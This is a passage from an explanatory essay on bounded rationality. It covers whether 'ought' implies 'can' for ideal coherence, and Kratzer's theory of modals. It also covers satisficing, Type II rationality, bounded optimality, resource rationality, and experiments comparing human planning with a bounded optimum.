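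This suggests a general reply for defenders of the ideal. It is pointless to command people to do what they cannot do, but we can evaluate their beliefs without commanding anything. An estimate of a city's population can be wrong even if the person had no way to get it right, and Belinda's belief in her son's innocence fits her evidence badly whether or not she could do better.

Feldman and Conee add that most students cannot reach the standard some teachers set for an A, and that normal people cannot meet some standards of artistic excellence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers these examples weaker because somebody can usually meet the standard. A teacher who gave an A only to students who proved that 0 = 1 would be completely unreasonable. The ideal of coherence falls between these cases because no human meets it, but it does not require a contradiction.

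*How We Choose our Beliefs* accepts that some uses of "ought" may not imply "can", but argues that anyone who adopts such a use for belief abandons the prescriptive use that is central to traditional epistemology and ethics. Telling Belinda that her belief does not fit the evidence does not give her anything she can do about it. Defenders of the ideal can still use it as a measure, but they then need a further argument that people who fall short of it are at fault. Carr says that we can measure ourselves against ideal rationality just as we can measure ourselves against celebrity beauty standards. The comparison is apt, but it also shows that we can measure ourselves against a standard without being at fault for falling short of it.

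### Which inability counts

It is also unclear in what sense humans cannot meet the ideal. An inability may be logical, physical, psychological or a matter of training.

A standard is logically impossible to meet if meeting it would involve a contradiction. An example is the norm of believing every truth, including the truth that one is uncertain of something. Coherence is logically possible, because someone who was certain of every truth about numbers and the weather, and of nothing false, would have coherent credences about both.

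Physical inability stops Beth, and it would also stop anyone who tried to write out a truth table for 138 propositions. The theorem of Mercier and colleagues establishes a stronger limit for credences about arithmetic, since no computer program could calculate a coherent set of them even with unlimited time and memory.

Belinda's inability is psychological. She is intelligent enough to assess the evidence but cannot bring herself to do it. The patients with the delusion are a borderline case, because their trouble may come from brain damage.

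A lack of training is a different kind of limit. Carr imagines someone who says "I can grasp my ankles from a standing backbend", meaning that their skeleton permits it and they would only need a few years of stretching. The same person could truthfully say "I can't", meaning that they would fall over if they tried it now. Equipment also matters. Polonioli (2015), in *Towards a Theory of Adaptive Rationality?*, gives the example of multiplying 34 by 78. Most people know how to break this into four easy multiplications but cannot remember all four results while adding them up. They can get the answer if they have a pencil.

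If only logical impossibility counted as inability, the principle would excuse no one from meeting the ideal, but it would not excuse Beth from lifting the truck either. If every lack of training counted, students could lower the pass mark by not studying. A reasonable reading has to fall between these extremes, and there are several candidates. John Gardner asks in *Reasons and Abilities* whether "can" refers to what I am able to do as things stand, what I could do if I were not weak-willed, or what is humanly possible even if I could never do it.

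Brennan and Southwood discuss a version of the principle in which "ought" implies "feasible". They imagine bad losers who cannot shake the winner's hand without smashing his face in. If the handshake is infeasible, perhaps they ought to do something else, such as walk straight off the court. This is good advice for them, but it also means that a bad temper lowers the standard of sportsmanship they are held to.

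Thorstad (2023), in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, proposes to hold fixed an agent's cognitive architecture, the features of a mind that stay constant over time and across tasks. These include the capacity of working memory, but not what a person has in mind at the moment. Thorstad argues that people cannot change their architecture at the moment of choice, just as they cannot grow a third arm when they need to lift something. They are still responsible for using a poor method if their architecture permits a better one. The proposal is plausible for the contestant and for people who reason carelessly, but less convincing for delusion. Thorstad holds that people could replace delusional reasoning with a better process, which may not be true of someone with a brain injury.

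In *Rational 'ought' implies 'can'* (2013), Ralph Wedgwood holds that every kind of "ought" implies some kind of "can", but that there are many kinds of "ought" and even more kinds of "can". If he is right, there may be no single inability that counts, and to evaluate the argument against the ideal we would need to know which "can" goes with which "ought".

### An ordering and a set of circumstances

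Carr answers this with a theory that the linguist Angelika Kratzer has developed since the 1970s to explain the meaning of words like "ought", "must" and "can". Its basic idea is that you ought to do the best thing possible, given the circumstances. The context of an "ought" sentence supplies an ordering of possibilities from worse to better and a set of fixed circumstances that determines which possibilities are open. "Kerry ought to do X" is true if Kerry does X in all the best possibilities that are open.

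The ordering comes from a list of ideals, which might be the laws of a country, the rules of a board game or a friend's preferences. If I(w) is the set of ideals that possibility w satisfies, then

w is at least as good as v exactly when I(w) ⊇ I(v)

In words, w must satisfy every ideal that v satisfies. Some pairs of possibilities have no ranking, because each satisfies an ideal that the other does not.

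In Carr's example, Kerry has library books due at 6 p.m. Suppose there are three ideals: Kerry returns the books by six, she returns them by tomorrow, and she pays any fine she owes.

| What Kerry does | Returned by six | Returned by tomorrow | No unpaid fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the books by six | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Returns them tomorrow and pays the fine | No | Yes | Yes |
| Returns them tomorrow without paying | No | Yes | No |
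| Keeps them but pays the fine | No | No | Yes |
| Keeps them and pays nothing | No | No | No |

If all five possibilities are open, the best is for Kerry to return the books by six, so she ought to do that. But it is 5:40, and she is an hour from the library. If we hold these facts fixed, returning the books by six is no longer open. The best remaining possibility is that she returns them tomorrow and pays the fine, so she ought to do that, given these facts. If we also hold fixed that she has no money, she ought to return them tomorrow without paying.

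Someone could say at the same time that Kerry ought to return the books by six and that, given the time, she ought to return them tomorrow, even though she can't do both. The two statements use the same ordering of possibilities but hold different circumstances fixed. Holding more circumstances fixed tends to make the requirement less demanding, because it removes some of the best possibilities.

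This theory includes a form of "ought implies can", because whatever Kerry ought to do, she does in some open possibility, and that is all "can" means here. But the "ought" and the "can" must hold the same circumstances fixed, which is a problem for the argument against the ideal. If we hold human memory and computing power fixed, humans cannot be fully coherent, and it is false that they ought to be. If we let these vary, humans can be fully coherent, and the argument's premise that they cannot is false. The ideal "ought" holds no cognitive limits fixed, so the argument does not refute it. Carr says this "ought" may imply little more than metaphysical possibility, meaning that things could have been that way, however different the world would have to be.

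### A reasoner who cannot check everything

Suppose someone's beliefs involve 138 independent propositions, and she has one free evening before signing a contract. It would be best if she found and repaired every contradiction in her beliefs, less good if she checked only the beliefs that bear on the contract and repaired the contradictions she found there, and worse still if she checked nothing. If we don't hold her cognitive limits fixed, she ought to repair every contradiction. Given that she has one evening and an ordinary brain, she ought to check the beliefs that bear on the contract. Both claims can be true, and she can violate the second by watching television all evening.

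Carr gives a similar pair of claims about memory. You ought never to forget any of your evidence, but if you do, your credences ought to fit all the evidence you still remember. Such back-up rules can require people to break one of the ideal rules. For example, an ideal agent always updates from the credences it already has, but in Carr's simplified list of norms, someone who started with unreasonable credences should instead adopt the credences they would have reached from a reasonable starting point with the same evidence.

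The theory is harder to apply to reasoning than to library books, because people can get things right by luck. The contestant could simply guess "181 and 457", and no limit on memory or speed rules this out. If the ordering ranks right answers above wrong ones, the best open possibility is still one where the contestant gives the right answer, so that is what the contestant ought to do in the bounded sense as well as the ideal one. Similarly, someone who can either take £5 or bet on a digit of π to win £8 does best in the possibility where they win the bet, although the sensible choice is to take the £5.

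To avoid this, the ordering could rank methods by how well they are expected to work, instead of ranking answers by whether they are right. The ideal and the bounded "ought" might still share one ordering, since an agent without limits would have a method that always gave the right answer. But expected utility theory does not supply such an ordering, because it evaluates acts and leaves open how the agent chooses them. Anyone who wants the two "oughts" to share an ordering has to add a ranking of methods and defend it.

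The comparison with the library is also imperfect because Kerry could have returned the books at noon, while no human has ever been able to check everything. Beth is a closer parallel. On Kratzer's theory, it is true that Beth ought to lift the truck if we do not hold her strength fixed, but it is hard to think of an occasion for saying so. Thorstad makes much the same comparison. He says we have no use for a second kind of rational action that ignores people's physical limits, and he is inclined to think the same of a second kind of rational thought that ignores their mental limits. Carr disagrees, arguing that only ideal evaluations are independent of convention and context. Kratzer's theory shows that the ideal and the bounded "ought" are compatible, but it cannot settle this dispute, because it applies equally well to the rules of Pictionary and so does not show that either "ought" has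 authority.

### The debate over human irrationality

Many psychologists have concluded from experiments since the 1970s that people are systematically irrational. This conclusion assumes that people ought to reason by principles based on logic, probability theory and the like, a view Stein called the "standard picture" of rationality in *Without Good Reason* (1996).

Some of those who resisted the verdict appealed to the principle that "ought" implies "can". They held that we should call someone irrational only if the person could have done better. The philosopher Stephen Stich wrote in 1990 that it seems perverse to fault people for not using a strategy that requires "a brain the size of a blimp". The psychologist Keith Stanovich calls people who take this position Apologists.

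The Apologists' case looks strongest for consistency. Polonioli considers a principle, discussed by Stein, that people should make sure a new belief is compatible with all their others before accepting it. A person with n beliefs has n(n − 1)/2 pairs to compare, so someone with 20 beliefs about each of 150 acquaintances has 3,000 beliefs and 4,498,500 pairs. Checking one pair a second would take about 156 eight-hour days, not the 1,562 that Polonioli gives. Polonioli's larger example, with 915,898,600 pairs, would take 31,802 days, or about 87 years, not 31,802 years. Checking the 3,000 beliefs in pairs would be extremely tedious but not impossible. The task becomes impossible when the person must also look for contradictions among larger groups of beliefs, as in Cherniak's calculation.

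Most of the errors psychologists have made famous do not involve such large tasks. The conjunction rule, for example, only forbids judging two things together (rain and thunder) more likely than one of them alone, as the farmer did. Polonioli cites Stein's argument that a human brain could plausibly apply this rule in real time. In Stanovich's experiments, most participants violated the rule, but some did not. The rule is therefore within human ability, so those who break it cannot be defended on the grounds that humans are unable to follow it.

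An Apologist could reply that some people are able to follow the rule and others are not. Stanovich and West found a link between cognitive ability and correct answers in Wason's puzzle, and that link extends to some other errors. It does not extend, for example, to the sunk-cost effect, in which people persist with a failing project because of what they have already spent on it.

What people can work out also depends on the wording of the problem. Suppose that one woman in 10,000 has HIV, and that a test detects every infection but also gives a positive result for 0.01 per cent of women without it. Many people take a positive result as near-proof of infection. They seem to do better with whole numbers. Of 10,000 women, one has HIV and tests positive, and about one of the other 9,999 also tests positive, so a woman who tests positive has about a one in two chance of being infected. Whether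 people "can" reason correctly about the test depends on whether we hold the wording fixed.

Stein concluded that an advanced cognitive science, rather than conceptual analysis, has to determine whether humans are rational. However, experiments can show what people can do under various conditions, but they can't show which of those conditions an evaluation should hold fixed.

### Success instead of ability

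Polonioli adopts Till Grüne-Yanoff's distinction between two ways a standard can be too demanding. A moral standard might require a great sacrifice, such as giving most of one's income to charity, or something impossible, such as saving someone whom one has no way of saving. The principle that "ought" implies "can" rules out only the impossible demand. People still have to do what they merely find difficult, such as filling in a tax return, even if they say they can't.

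Polonioli (2016), in *Reconsidering the normative argument from bounded rationality*, proposes basing the argument instead on adaptive success, which is how well a way of thinking serves people's goals. As the example of the farmer's neighbour showed, an exact method is sometimes not worth using, even for people who can use it. Shira Elqayam imagines someone who finds hard thinking painful and wants the right answer to a probability problem, but also wants to spend as little effort as possible. Skipping the calculation may serve that person's goals better overall.

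We can represent success as a weighted sum of the things a person values. Suppose an exact method scores 10 for accuracy and takes 4 units of effort, while a shortcut scores 8 and takes 1. If accuracy and effort matter equally, the shortcut is better, by 7 to 6. If accuracy matters twice as much, the exact method is better, by 16 to 15. Polonioli suggests that accuracy may matter more than speed when people decide whom to marry.

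This argument covers more cases than the appeal to inability, but Polonioli acknowledges two drawbacks. First, it is no longer an independent objection to the psychologists who find people irrational, because it is one case of the general claim that violating the rules of logic and probability can serve people's goals. Second, it is unclear whether it supports an optimistic view of human rationality, because it excuses only people whose shortcuts work well enough to be worth the loss of accuracy, whereas the appeal to inability excuses everyone who could not have done better.

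A test of success still needs some account of ability. Thorstad combines the two in *Inquiry under bounds* (2024), where accuracy makes outcomes better and effort makes them worse, but agents' limited abilities matter because "ought" implies "can". Such a combination seems hard to avoid. Seeing the factors of 82,717 at a glance would be perfectly accurate and take almost no effort, so under a test that compared every conceivable method, the contestant ought to use it. To exclude it, we have to specify which methods are available to the contestant before we ask which is best.

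## The best choice under limits

Since the 1950s, economists, statisticians, computer scientists and psychologists have proposed several standards of choice that make some allowance for the limits of thinking. These standards differ in whether they evaluate the option an agent chooses, the process of choosing it, the program that carries out the process, or a strategy that a mind uses repeatedly.

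### Two routes

A traveller can take either of two routes to a town. One is worth 10 and the other 6, but the traveller does not know which is which. A map and a timetable in the traveller's bag contain enough information to identify the better route, so an agent without limits would know it immediately and get 10. The traveller has to work it out, and each minute spent doing so lowers the value of the trip by 0.5.

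Suppose the traveller has three methods. Guessing takes no time and is right half the time. A heuristic, such as taking the route with fewer train changes, takes one minute and is right nine times in ten. A full calculation takes three minutes and is always right.

| Method | Average value of the route | Cost of thinking | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8 | 0 | 8.0 |
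| Heuristic | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6 | 0.5 | 9.1 |
| Full calculation | 10 | 1.5 | 8.5 |

The heuristic is best here only because of how much a minute is worth to the traveller. If a minute is worth m, guessing is worth 8, the heuristic 9.6 − m and the full calculation 10 − 3m. The full calculation is best when m is below 0.2, as for a traveller with a free afternoon. The heuristic is best when m is between 0.2 and 1.6, and guessing is best when m is above 1.6, as for a traveller whose train is about to leave.

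### Satisficing

In a 1955 paper, Herbert Simon proposed replacing expected utility maximization with a simpler rule, now known as satisficing. The agent sets an aspiration level, the lowest value it would accept, then considers options one at a time and takes the first that reaches this level. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) gives the example of someone choosing among seven gambles who wants to win at least $5. If every payoff of the second gamble is between $5.50 and $9.75, the person can take it without looking at the remaining five.

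Satisficing requires much less of an agent than expected utility theory does, and it works even for goals that the agent cannot weigh against each other. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the economist Reinhard Selten gave each goal its own aspiration level, which the agent raises or lowers depending on which options are feasible. Someone looking for a flat could insist on a rent below £900 and a commute under forty minutes without deciding how many pounds a minute is worth.

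But whether a choice is good enough depends heavily on the aspiration level. A traveller who would accept 6 can take either route, while one who wants at least 8 must take the better route, and satisficing provides no way to find out which that is. Without some account of the right level, agents could meet the standard just by aiming low.

In some problems we can calculate the right level. Suppose that flats are worth anything from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, that there is no end of flats to see, and that each viewing costs 2. Someone who has found a flat worth *a* has a chance of (100 − a)/100 that the next one is better, and if it is, it will be better by (100 − a)/2 on average. The expected gain from another viewing is therefore

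(100 − a)² / 200

which equals the cost of 2 when a is 80. The best policy is to take the first flat worth at least 80. If a viewing costs 8, the level falls to 60. Lieder and Griffiths cite a more general result by Andrew Caplin and colleagues, who showed that satisficing with an adjustable aspiration level is the best strategy for certain problems in which information is costly.

This makes satisficing less arbitrary, but it requires solving an optimization problem, and Simon had introduced the rule for people who "have not the wits to maximize". It also assumes that the agent should search and then stop. The traveller has to choose among three quite different methods, and adjusting an aspiration level does not settle which one to use.

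### Procedural rationality

In 1976 Simon distinguished two kinds of rationality. A choice is substantively rational if it is a good way to achieve the agent's goals in the circumstances. It is procedurally rational if it results from appropriate deliberation. A traveller who uses the heuristic takes the worse route on one trip in ten and gets 6 − 0.5 = 5.5. On that trip, the traveller has made a poor choice by a good process. A traveller who makes a lucky guess gets 10 by a worse process.

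Many economists allowed for limits differently. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that a model can treat people as if they maximized utility, whatever goes on in their heads. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists extended this approach by adding constraints, so that the model treats people as if they had solved a harder optimization problem. Simon thought this left out what most needed explaining, including how people search, when they stop, and how they combine what they find.

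"Appropriate deliberation" is still too vague to serve as a standard. The encyclopedia describes procedural rationality as managing the trade-off between the quality of a decision and the resources used to make it, which suggests that deliberation is appropriate when it best balances the two. I. J. Good had already proposed a standard of this kind.

### Type II rationality

Good observed in 1952 that the rules of rational behaviour take time and effort to follow. In 1971 he called ordinary maximization of expected utility "type I" and defined "type II" as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". The computer scientists Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, quote this definition and try to make it precise.

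On one interpretation, Type II rationality evaluates a single decision by comparing every course of deliberation the agent could have followed and the act each would have led to. Good's own example was chess. A chess program looks ahead by examining positions one after another. Under a time limit, a Type II rational program examines whichever positions lead it to the best move it could have found in time.

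If we judge each course of deliberation by its actual result, no course does better than a lucky guess, as with the contestant and the factors of 82,717. By this standard, when the left-hand route is better, the traveller should guess "left" and set off at once, which gets him the full 10.

We could instead judge methods by their average results, which would make the heuristic best, but we would have to specify what we are averaging over. We can't use the traveller's own credences if they are coherent, because a coherent traveller would already be certain of the answer. We could average over many trips with different maps, but Good seemed to have a single decision in mind.

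Russell and Subramanian also object that finding the best way to deliberate about each decision can take more computation than the decision is worth. They conclude that we should evaluate an agent's design over all the situations it may face.

### Bounded optimality

Russell and Subramanian distinguish a machine from the program it runs. A machine M, such as a particular computer, can run a certain set of programs. Running a program *l* on M in an environment E leads to some sequence of events, and a utility function gives those events a value, V(l, M, E). If the agent may face any of a set **E** of environments, each with probability p(E), the value of the program is the average

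V(l, M, **E**) = Σ p(E)·V(l, M, E)

and the bounded-optimal program is the one for which this average is highest:

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, **E**), over all programs l that M can run

"Argmax" stands for whichever program gives the highest value, and several may tie.

The formula has no separate term for time spent computing and doesn't need one, because the environment keeps changing while the program runs. Russell and Subramanian point out that an ordinary computer can run a program that searches a chess game to the end and then plays a perfect move. Such a program might take 10^50 times too long, so it would lose every tournament game on time. They call it calculatively rational, meaning that it eventually returns the choice that was right when it started computing.

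Perfect rationality requires an agent to behave as well as any conceivable agent could, while bounded optimality requires it only to behave as well as the best program its machine can run in the time available. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold any one of 2^67,108,864 different programs, and at least one of them has the best expected results in tournament chess. Some program for the machine can therefore always meet the standard of bounded optimality, even if no designer can find it.

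Averaging over environments also keeps a program from ranking highly because of a lucky answer. If the ten-second factoring contest only ever used the number 82,717, the best program would be one that prints "181 and 457". If the contest could use any five-digit number, that program would nearly always lose, and one that tries small divisors would do better. The probabilities in the formula describe which problem the agent will face, so they don't require anyone to be uncertain about arithmetic. The drawback is that the best program depends on the set of environments, which someone has to choose.

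The difference between programs and methods becomes clear when the time available varies. Russell and Subramanian study simple agents with a stock of decision procedures, each with a known quality and running time. Their example is a mail-sorting machine that can use several neural networks to read postcodes, some quick and some accurate. The machine jams if the next letter arrives before it has dealt with the last.

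The traveller's three methods fit this scheme, with qualities of 8, 9.6 and 10 and running times of 0, 1 and 3 minutes. Russell and Subramanian prove that when each minute lowers the value of the result by a fixed amount, the best program runs only the procedure with the highest quality after subtracting the loss from its running time. When the only time pressure is a known deadline, the best program runs the highest-quality procedure that finishes by the deadline. A traveller with two minutes should use the heuristic, and one with three minutes should calculate.

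An unpredictable deadline is more interesting. Suppose that thinking costs nothing, but a driver will ask which way to go at some moment in the next ten minutes, with every moment equally likely. The traveller could guess, then apply the heuristic, then calculate, and give the best answer so far when the driver asks. There is a 0.1 chance that the driver asks before the heuristic has finished, a 0.3 chance that the driver asks during the calculation, and a 0.6 chance that the calculation has finished by then. This program is worth

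0.1 × 8 + 0.3 × 9.6 + 0.6 × 10 = 9.68

The best program runs the guess, the heuristic and the calculation in sequence. Stopping after the heuristic would be worth 9.44, and skipping the heuristic would be worth 9.4.

For most realistic tasks, nobody can find the best program. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. Roughly, a program meets this standard if, on a machine that is faster by some constant factor, it would match the best program on the original machine for all sufficiently hard problems.

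### Resource rationality

Psychologists have applied the same idea to people. Lieder and Griffiths start from the set of heuristics that a given brain can carry out. The resource-rational heuristic for a situation is the one with the highest value of

E[u(result)] − E[cost]

where E stands for the expected value, u(result) is the utility of the judgment or decision that the heuristic produces, and the cost depends on how long the heuristic takes and how much of the mind it occupies. This is an opportunity cost, since attention spent on one decision is not available for the next. The economist George Stigler had counted the cost of gathering information, such as visiting several shops to compare their prices. Lieder and Griffiths also count the cost of thinking about the information. A shopper who has all the prices may still do best just to compare them, without imagining every situation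 in which each product might be useful.

Lieder and Griffiths think that evolution, childhood development and learning have already found good heuristics for most decisions, so they do not assume that people solve this equation before deciding. Because these processes also have limited information, they define a second, more lenient standard, under which a heuristic is best if it has the highest expected value given what experience has revealed about the environment.

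The philosopher Icard (2023), in *Resource Rationality*, writes the value of a program π as

V(π) = U(π) − C(π)

where U is how well the program does at its task and C is what it costs to run. A program is resource rational to the extent that V is high, so the standard comes in degrees. The traveller's full calculation, at 8.5, is less resource rational than the heuristic but more so than a guess.

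Icard describes two ways to apply the formula. We can estimate in detail how much to deduct for the resources each program uses, or we can rule out programs that exceed some budget and rank the rest by performance alone. The two methods can favour different programs. If the traveller has a budget of five minutes and we ignore differences in time within it, the full calculation is best. If we instead deduct 0.5 for each minute, the heuristic is best.

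Satisficing fits the second approach. We count every program that reaches the aspiration level as equally good, so there is nothing left to maximize. The economists William Baumol and Richard Quandt joked that satisficing is constrained maximization "with only constraints and no maximization".

Proponents of resource rationality have not always been clear about whether it is a norm. In their 2020 article, Lieder and Griffiths say that bounded optimality provides "a realistic normative standard" for mental strategies. But they also say that resource rationality is a "methodological device" for building models and was not designed as a new standard for assessing people's judgments. More recent statements emphasize the normative use more. In the abstract of a 2025 tutorial, Icard describes the theory as both a framework for normative assessment and a source of hypotheses about how the mind works.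 In *The Rational Use of Cognitive Resources* (2026), Lieder, Callaway and Griffiths treat rational action as a question of how we should best use limited resources, and include work on improving people's decisions.

### Different verdicts on one trip

Suppose the traveller uses the heuristic, and this happens to be the one trip in ten on which it picks the worse route. The standards evaluate different things, so they can disagree about whether the traveller did well:

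| Standard | What it evaluates | Did the traveller do well? |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility without limits | An act | No, because the map showed that the other route was worth 10 |
| Satisficing | An option and when to stop searching | Yes if the aspiration level was 6, no if it was 8 |
| Procedural rationality | A process of deliberation | Yes, if this was a sensible way to decide |
| Type II rationality | The deliberation and act in one decision | Yes judged by average results, no judged by actual results |
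| Bounded optimality | A program, across a set of environments | Yes, if no program the traveller could run does better across them |
| Resource rationality | A mental strategy | Yes, if no strategy available to the traveller's brain has a better balance of results and costs |

Standards that evaluate programs or strategies penalize agents less for bad luck, but they are harder to apply. We can see from a single trip that the traveller took the worse route, but to find out whether the traveller used the best strategy, we need to know how the alternatives would have done on many other trips.

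### Testing people against a bounded optimum

Psychologists can make that comparison in the laboratory if the task is simple enough. Callaway, van Opheusden and colleagues (2022), in *Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning*, compared people's planning with the best possible planning for someone for whom each step of thought takes effort. Since nobody can observe thoughts directly, they designed a game in which people had to plan by clicking.

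Participants moved a cartoon spider through a web, three steps at a time. Each of the 16 places it could visit hid a gain or loss of 5 or 10 points, and all four values were equally likely. Clicking on a place revealed its value but meant waiting three seconds. People could click only on places next to the start or to one they had already revealed, and they could stop clicking and move the spider at any time. After some practice, each person played 25 rounds and earned a cent for every two points.

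Each click stands for one step of thinking, and its cost includes the wait. For any cost per click, the researchers could calculate the strategy that maximizes points minus costs. The strategy specifies which place to examine next and when to stop.

The first experiment had 95 participants. On average, they earned 4.94 points more per round than they would have by clicking at random, and 0.92 fewer than was possible with the same number of clicks. They explored the most promising path 81.5 per cent of the time, compared with 51.7 per cent for random clicking and between 74.6 and 100 per cent for the optimal strategy, depending on the cost of a click. They were further from the optimum in deciding when to stop, and gave too little weight to how far the best path was ahead of the next best.

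The optimal strategy best explained the clicks of 45 people. The clicks of another 41 fitted some version of a simpler strategy of always exploring the path that currently looks best. In this web, the simpler strategy does almost as well as the optimal one, so using it is hardly a mistake.

A second experiment, with 298 participants, tested whether people change their strategy when the best strategy changes. Each web now had four separate paths. In one version, the large gains and losses were all at the start of the paths, so it was best to look at the first step of each. In another, they were all at the end, so it was best to follow one path to the end before trying the next. People changed their clicking accordingly.

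In a third experiment, people could click anywhere. When the largest values were at the ends of the paths, they most often began there and worked backwards, as the optimal strategy does. When large values were equally likely everywhere, they preferred to work forwards from the start. In 92.4 per cent of their clicks they chose a place whose predecessor they had already revealed, compared with 75.5 per cent for the optimal strategy. Callaway and colleagues suggest that planning out of order may take extra effort.

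These results are good evidence that people can come close to a bounded optimum in a small task with plenty of practice and immediate feedback, but weaker evidence about everyday planning. The screen kept showing everything people had revealed, so they had little to remember, and the researchers acknowledge that having to click may change how people plan.

### Fitting costs to behaviour

A common objection to this kind of research is that whenever people depart from the optimum, a researcher can suggest another limit or cost that would make their behaviour optimal. The explanation of why people preferred to work forwards illustrates this. Lieder and Griffiths even make it part of their method. The researcher defines the problem, makes assumptions about the mind's operations and their costs, works out the best algorithm, compares it with what people do, and revises the assumptions if the two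 differ.

In the example of the two routes, a single choice of method cannot show that the traveller chose badly, because each of the three methods is optimal at some cost per minute. If the traveller guesses, we can say that a minute must cost at least 1.6, and if the traveller does the full calculation, we can say that it must cost at most 0.2.

Icard replies that researchers have to use the same conversion factor between resources and utility for every program, which severely limits what they can explain away. Suppose the traveller has a fourth method, which takes two minutes and is right 92 times in 100. It is worth 9.68 − 2m. It beats the heuristic only if a minute is worth less than 0.08, and beats the full calculation only if a minute is worth more than 0.32. Both conditions can't hold at once, so a traveller who uses the fourth method is making a mistake whatever a minute is worth.

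Several choices together reveal more than a single choice does. Suppose the traveller guesses when the routes are worth 10 and 6, but does the full calculation when they are worth 10 and 9. Guessing makes sense only if a minute is worth at least 1.6, and calculating only if it is worth at most 0.05. If a minute is worth the same both times, at least one of the choices was wrong.

Icard's reply works only if researchers also don't add new kinds of burden to their models. Otherwise, we could still excuse the traveller by supposing that leaving a close decision unresolved is so unpleasant that calculating brings relief. The planning study is most convincing where it allows little scope for such added assumptions. Callaway and colleagues fitted their models to some of each person's choices and used them to predict the rest. The change of strategy between webs followed from where the large values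 were. Their idea that planning out of order takes extra effort still needs a separate test.

People can also make mistakes by a bounded standard that would not be mistakes by the ideal one. Lieder and Griffiths discuss experiments in which people judge whether more dots on a screen are moving left or right, and try to earn as many points per second as possible over a long series of judgments. People look at the dots for too long before answering. If time didn't matter, this would not be a mistake, because extra evidence could only help. The experimenters set the value of time themselves, so they did not have to infer it from how long people looked.

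The seriousness of the objection depends on what the model is for. Defenders of the method accept that a good fit can show only that assuming people use their minds optimally helped to find a good explanation, not that the assumption is true. But someone evaluating people's choices cannot infer the costs from those same choices, because that would derive the standard from the behaviour being judged. The costs have to be measured independently, for example with a clock, an hourly wage or a memory test.

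### What to build and what to do

Russell and Subramanian wrote for people who design artificial agents. They evaluated programs because designers control them, and they treated the utility function as part of the designer's problem, whether or not the agent represents it. One objection to this approach is that the best program for an agent may not make the agent do what it ought to do.

Philosophers raise this objection in debates about decision theory for artificial agents, often using Newcomb's problem. An agent can take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open one containing £1,000. A reliable predictor has put £1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. A designer who knows that the predictor will examine the agent's program should build an agent that takes only the closed box, because such agents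 usually get the million. But by the time the agent chooses, the million is either in the box or not, and in both cases the agent gets £1,000 more by taking both boxes. Causal decision theorists conclude that the agent ought to take both, even though the designer was right to build one that would not. Their opponents find it odd for a theory of rational choice to imply that we should build agents that violate it.

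Limits on computation can produce a similar conflict without a predictor. Suppose a company builds delivery robots that use the traveller's heuristic. On one trip in a hundred, a road sign shows that the heuristic has picked the worse route. Checking for signs would reduce the value of every trip by 0.1 and add 4 on one trip in a hundred, or 0.04 per trip on average. The best program therefore does not check, so a robot occasionally drives past a sign and takes the worse route. It is doubtful that the robot ought to have taken that route, even though the company built the right program.

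A defender of bounded optimality can reply that the robot can respond to the sign only if its program checks for signs, and that any such program would do worse overall. This is a good answer to someone who says the company should have built a different robot, but it does not show that the robot took the right route. A defender of the ideal can use Bales's distinction to say that bounded optimality identifies the best decision procedure, while expected utility still determines which act was right.

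The objection is stronger when the designer and the agent have different interests. A program may be bounded optimal for the company because it maximizes deliveries per hour, regardless of the effect on anyone else. People have no designer, but their interests can also differ from what the standard maximizes. Icard notes that the utility in his formula could represent pleasure, the agent's preferences, what is objectively good, or the number of the agent's offspring, among other things. A mental habit that is optimal for leaving many descendants may be bad for someone with other goals. The standard bears on what an agent has reason to do only if the utility function represents something the agent has reason to pursue.

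People can also shape their own habits to some extent, and Icard suggests using his formula to assess which "habits of mind" are worth cultivating. For a traveller who makes a similar trip every week, choosing a method is therefore a question of what the traveller ought to do as well as a question of design. But deciding to adopt a habit is separate from deciding to follow it on a particular day. Icard distinguishes choosing not to maximize from choosing an option that is plainly worse than another. A traveller who has sensibly decided not to look for signs, but happens to notice one, saves no effort by ignoring it. The best habit for someone who can notice signs without effort is to use the heuristic unless a sign comes into view.

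## The regress of deciding how to decide

The traveller with two routes does best on average by using the heuristic. But to find that out, the traveller has to compare the three methods, and comparing takes time too. Suppose it takes three minutes, at a cost of 0.5 a minute:

| What the traveller does | Net value |
|---|---|
| Guesses straight away | 8.0 |
| Calculates straight away | 8.5 |
| Uses the heuristic straight away | 9.1 |
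| Compares the methods, then uses the heuristic | 9.1 − 1.5 = 7.6 |

A traveller who searches for the best method and finds it still ends up worse off than one who just guesses. Perhaps the traveller should first ask whether a comparison is worthwhile. For someone who would otherwise guess, the heuristic adds 1.1 per trip, so a comparison that uses up 1.5 is worthwhile if the traveller can use the result on two trips. But working this out also takes time, and so does deciding whether to work it out.

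This regress, which makes it doubtful that there is a best method, is one of two problems for theories of limited agents that Thorstad (2022) sets out in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*. The other, which he calls rational irrationality, is that a method it is rational to use sometimes produces a choice that looks irrational, as when the heuristic picks the route worth 6. This makes it unclear whether a standard for limited agents should evaluate their methods, their choices or both.

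### Problems about problems

Leonard Savage suspected in 1954 that treating calculation as an act to be decided on would lead to "fruitless and endless regression". The economist Conlisk, in *Why Bounded Rationality?*, writes P for an ordinary decision problem and F(P) for the same problem with the cost of solving P included. Solving F(P) has a cost too, which appears only in F(F(P)), and so on. Each new problem is often harder than the last. It is therefore odd to explain people's imperfect choices by saying they cannot solve P, and then assume they solve F(P) perfectly.

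Conlisk advises economists to study P and F(P) and, at least at first, ignore the rest. This is sensible for building models, but it does not explain why an agent would be right to stop there.

Thorstad describes a similar series of problems for someone saving for retirement. The first is how much to save. The next adds ways of deciding on an amount, and the one after that adds ways of choosing among those ways. He thinks a solution to the regress should identify which problem the agent faces, show that this problem typically has a rational answer, and explain how an agent with limited powers could face it.

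### A firm that pays for its own calculations

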